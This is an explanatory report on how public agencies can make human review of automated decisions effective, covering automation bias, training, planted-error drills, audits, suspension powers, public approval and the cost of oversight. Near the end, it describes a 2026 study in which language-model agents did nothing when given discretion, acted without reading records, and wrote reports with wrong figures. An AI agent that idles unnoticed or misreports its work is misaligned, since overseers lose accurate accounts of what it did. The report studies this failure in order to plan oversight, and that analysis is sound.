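Confidence may explain some of the variation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which people solving puzzles, 27 in all, had first disagreed with an AI. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% when most confident. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the sample is small, but the result suggests that recording a first answer will do little to keep a reviewer who is unsure of the rules from deferring to the software.

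An agency could make better use of a reviewer's first answer by keeping it and comparing it with the AI's. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party settle any disagreements. In their first experiment, this would have caught at least two-thirds of the wrong ratings. It would also have created a lot of work, because 65% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's answer disagreed with it at least once in the two cases where it was right.

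Reviewers who judge every claim before seeing the software's answer have to do the whole assessment by hand. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests this approach for tasks that are not urgent. Using it on only a random sample of claims would take much less work and would still show how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the software's answer.

### Training and better screens

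Training is meant to correct misplaced trust and restore lost skills. Skitka's students benefited only a little from learning about automation bias, but the EDPS cites research in which people became less prone to it after seeing the system fail during training. A benefit agency could train reviewers this way cheaply, using real awards that its software got wrong. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say it is not yet clear what good training looks like, so an agency should test whether its own course works.

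Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough to rely on. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When an AI showed a wrong label without explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When it gave written reasoning instead, the tutors did not do significantly better than the public.

Explanations can make reviewers worse at spotting errors. In an experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. But the EDPS also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, especially when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from being right.

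The difference may arise partly because some explanations make an answer easier to check, while others only make it easier to believe. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes tools that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves from tools that help them understand how reliable the system is. For Dana's advance, the first kind might show her payslips beside the fraud flag, while the second might show that the model is only 60% confident. The confidence figure could help a caseworker decide which claims to check, but the payslips would let them find out whether the flag was wrong.

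Better screens can also help reviewers choose where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or the kinds of answer the AI marked badly. The researchers did not measure whether this caught more errors.

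A longer study shows a limit to what interface design can do. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. In the last weeks, the researchers added features such as a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share them with other tutors. The tutors liked both but still doubted that their corrections mattered. The university had used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Allegheny's screeners had a similar complaint about the feedback they sent, which a new interface would not have resolved.

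### Time, caseloads and paperwork

Reviewers need time to check decisions, which agencies can provide by setting hours aside for review and limiting caseloads. The EDPS says organisations should give reviewers enough time, and that the amount depends on the task. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff numbers to rise with the number of automated decisions, and advise agencies to be "extremely cautious" about adopting AI they cannot supervise in the long term.

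Nobody seems to have tested a caseload limit in a benefit office. The experiments on time pressure suggest that more time would help some reviewers, but they don't show how much. More time would not help a reviewer who lacks the necessary evidence or whose manager discourages overrides.

A limit on each reviewer's caseload can also make claimants wait longer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when a shortage of reviewers delays decisions. The agency would then pay some people who don't qualify, but it would have a financial reason to hire more reviewers.

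If reviewers have to explain an override but can accept an output with one click, the extra work discourages them from disagreeing. A relatively easy change would be to ask for a short reason either way. If reviewers override the output on ten of 1,000 claims, a 30-minute form for each override takes five hours in total, while a one-minute reason for every claim takes about 17. Asking for one-minute reasons on a random tenth of all claims, whatever the reviewer decides, would take less than two hours.

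Many systems make effective review harder. In Catalonia, officials use software called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and an official who changes its rating needs a second person's approval. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The approval rule may contribute to the low rate of disagreement. Officials also probably don't know the 18% figure, because the system doesn't show it to them.

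Neither guide recommends requiring the same paperwork for accepting an output as for rejecting it. The EDPS says reviewers might need to explain why they reject an output but does not mention explaining why they accept one. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Agencies therefore have little evidence for making overrides harder, and requiring equal paperwork is also untested.

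### Planted errors and random audits

An agency can plant errors to find out whether reviewers notice them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly altering an AI's advice to see whether the user rejects it, and compares this to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into baggage scans and tell screeners at once whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this kind of exercise to keep reviewers alert, but gives no figures on how well it works.

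Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A fair test of over-reliance must therefore measure how well reviewers do without the software. If a caseworker would have got a rule wrong anyway, accepting the software's wrong answer shows a gap in knowledge, but not necessarily too much trust.

The agency should also include some correct outputs to see whether reviewers have started rejecting everything. Results for one person will be imprecise. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If an office catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. These tests are therefore better for judging an office than for disciplining an individual.

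Hunter and colleagues suggest warning reviewers who fail a drill, then sending them on a course if they keep failing. They recognise that widespread failure may point to a problem with the system, and that drills can make staff anxious or lead them to distrust good advice. A warning will not help a reviewer who missed the error because she had 90 seconds for the claim.

An agency can only plant errors of kinds it already knows about. The designers of the Dutch student-grant system could not have planted their own misreading of the travel rule, because they thought their reading was correct. Random audits can find such mistakes if the auditor works from the law and the original evidence, without seeing the software's answer.

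The EDPS recommends having two people assess important decisions, either one after the other or independently. Independent assessment prevents the first person from influencing the second, but doubles the work. Skitka found that having a second person watch did not significantly reduce errors, so asking a second person to approve what is on the same screen may add little.

The size of an audit matters too. If the software is wrong in 1% of accepted cases, an audit of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. But if 2% of claimants are foster parents, only about six of those 300 cases will involve foster parents. An agency that suspects a problem with a small group has to select extra cases from that group.

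The EDPS points out that audits usually happen after the decision, when the harm may already have occurred, and that they do not protect people outside the sample. An audit helps those people only if the agency uses the findings to correct the system and search for similar cases.

### Power to change or stop the system

Frontline staff should not have to keep correcting the same mistake. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of software that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They want someone with more authority to fix the software itself.

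Some mistakes are serious enough that the agency should stop using the software. The evidence for giving someone the power to stop it comes from past failures rather than trials. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Robodebt's critics inside the government also largely lacked the power to change that system.

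Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say staff should be able to switch efficiently to a process without AI. This requires keeping enough trained people to run that process. An office that needs 400 staff hours a month with its software and 600 without would need 50% more staff time as soon as the software stopped. If the office can't find that time, managers may leave a faulty system running to avoid a backlog like Michigan's. Agreeing in advance on an error rate that triggers suspension might make it easier to decide to stop the software, but only if the office has people to take over.

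### Approval before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which puts much of the effort into deciding whether an agency should use an algorithm at all. The agency must first justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that any human review works. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan.

Green starts with "red lines" that exclude uses that would be wrong however accurate the software was. For other uses, the algorithm's role should depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and is open to inspection. Higher-stakes decisions require stronger evidence of trustworthiness.

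| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

A correctly coded 55p calculation for Universal Credit would fall in the bottom-left box, where Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Poland's profiling tool would probably belong in the top-right box, so Polish caseworkers would not have had a profile to override.

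If people and software will work together, Green wants developers to test the combination first with members of the public and then with practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would adopt the system only if the tests showed that it improved decisions, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. Laboratory tests leave out backlogs and managers, so a system could pass them and still fail in an office. A limited live trial with random assignment, as in Colorado, would provide better evidence but would expose real families to the system.

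*Read and Ignore* (2026) offers a test for language-model agents, which can carry out tasks in an agency's records. The agents read the records but did not act when they had discretion, and they acted without reading when they were instructed to act. An agency can run the test before giving an agent access to live records, but it has to decide for itself what failure rate is acceptable.

Green's example of public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. They have to publish a report on its uses and effects, which the council discusses at a public meeting before voting. National agencies could invite public comments, as American agencies do when they write regulations.

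Consultation can be as superficial as human review. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that 30 days may be too short to examine a system that took years to build. They want claimants to be paid for their time, without a cut in their benefits, and to have formal powers to obtain information. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, based on research in eight European countries, found that caseworkers and claimants rarely have a direct part in designing these systems. It recommends a national ombudsman for algorithms and a European public register that includes simple rule-based software.

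Public approval also may not protect an unpopular minority. Dutch politicians wanted tough action on benefit fraud and might well have approved the childcare model if asked. The written evidence would matter more in such a case, because it could show who the model was likely to harm.

Green also argues that better human review could strengthen the case for an unjust system. The Dutch department, for example, could have pointed to excellent reviewers while still applying its harsh recovery rule.

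### Does proper review cancel the savings?

Agencies often buy software to save staff time, but careful review also takes staff time. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the hoped-for gains. In a hypothetical office where staff take 15 minutes to decide a claim by hand, 1,000 claims would take 250 hours.

| How staff review the software's decisions | Staff hours | Hours saved |
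|---|---|---|
| Glance at every decision for 3 minutes | 50 | 200 |
| Check every decision for 10 minutes | 167 | 83 |
| Decide every claim by hand before seeing the software's answer | 250 | 0 |
| Check the 200 riskiest decisions for 10 minutes, and decide 50 random others by hand | 46 | 204 |

Checking every decision properly would remove more than half of the savings. The last arrangement costs slightly less than glancing at every decision, and the agency can use the random cases to estimate how many errors it is missing. But no one reviews the decisions about 750 claimants, and those decisions would probably count as solely automated under the British regulator's draft guidance. The arrangement also works only if the agency can tell which decisions are risky.

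Poor review can cost an agency more than it saves, as it did when the Australian government had to refund debts it had collected through Robodebt. But most errors never lead to refunds on that scale, and an agency that underpays people who don't complain may save money by reviewing badly. The case for careful review therefore can't depend only on the agency's budget.

Software can also be useful without saving staff time. Child-protection teams in Colorado still discussed every report, but children suffered less harm when the teams could see the software's score. Under Green's approach, an agency would have little reason to adopt a system that neither improves decisions nor saves money once reviewers have enough time.

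The newest systems may take the most work to check. *Read and Ignore* points out that when an agent does nothing, a member of staff has to notice, and when it writes a report with a wrong budget figure, someone has to compare the report with the records. An agency that leaves out the time spent on these checks will overestimate how much time the agent saves.
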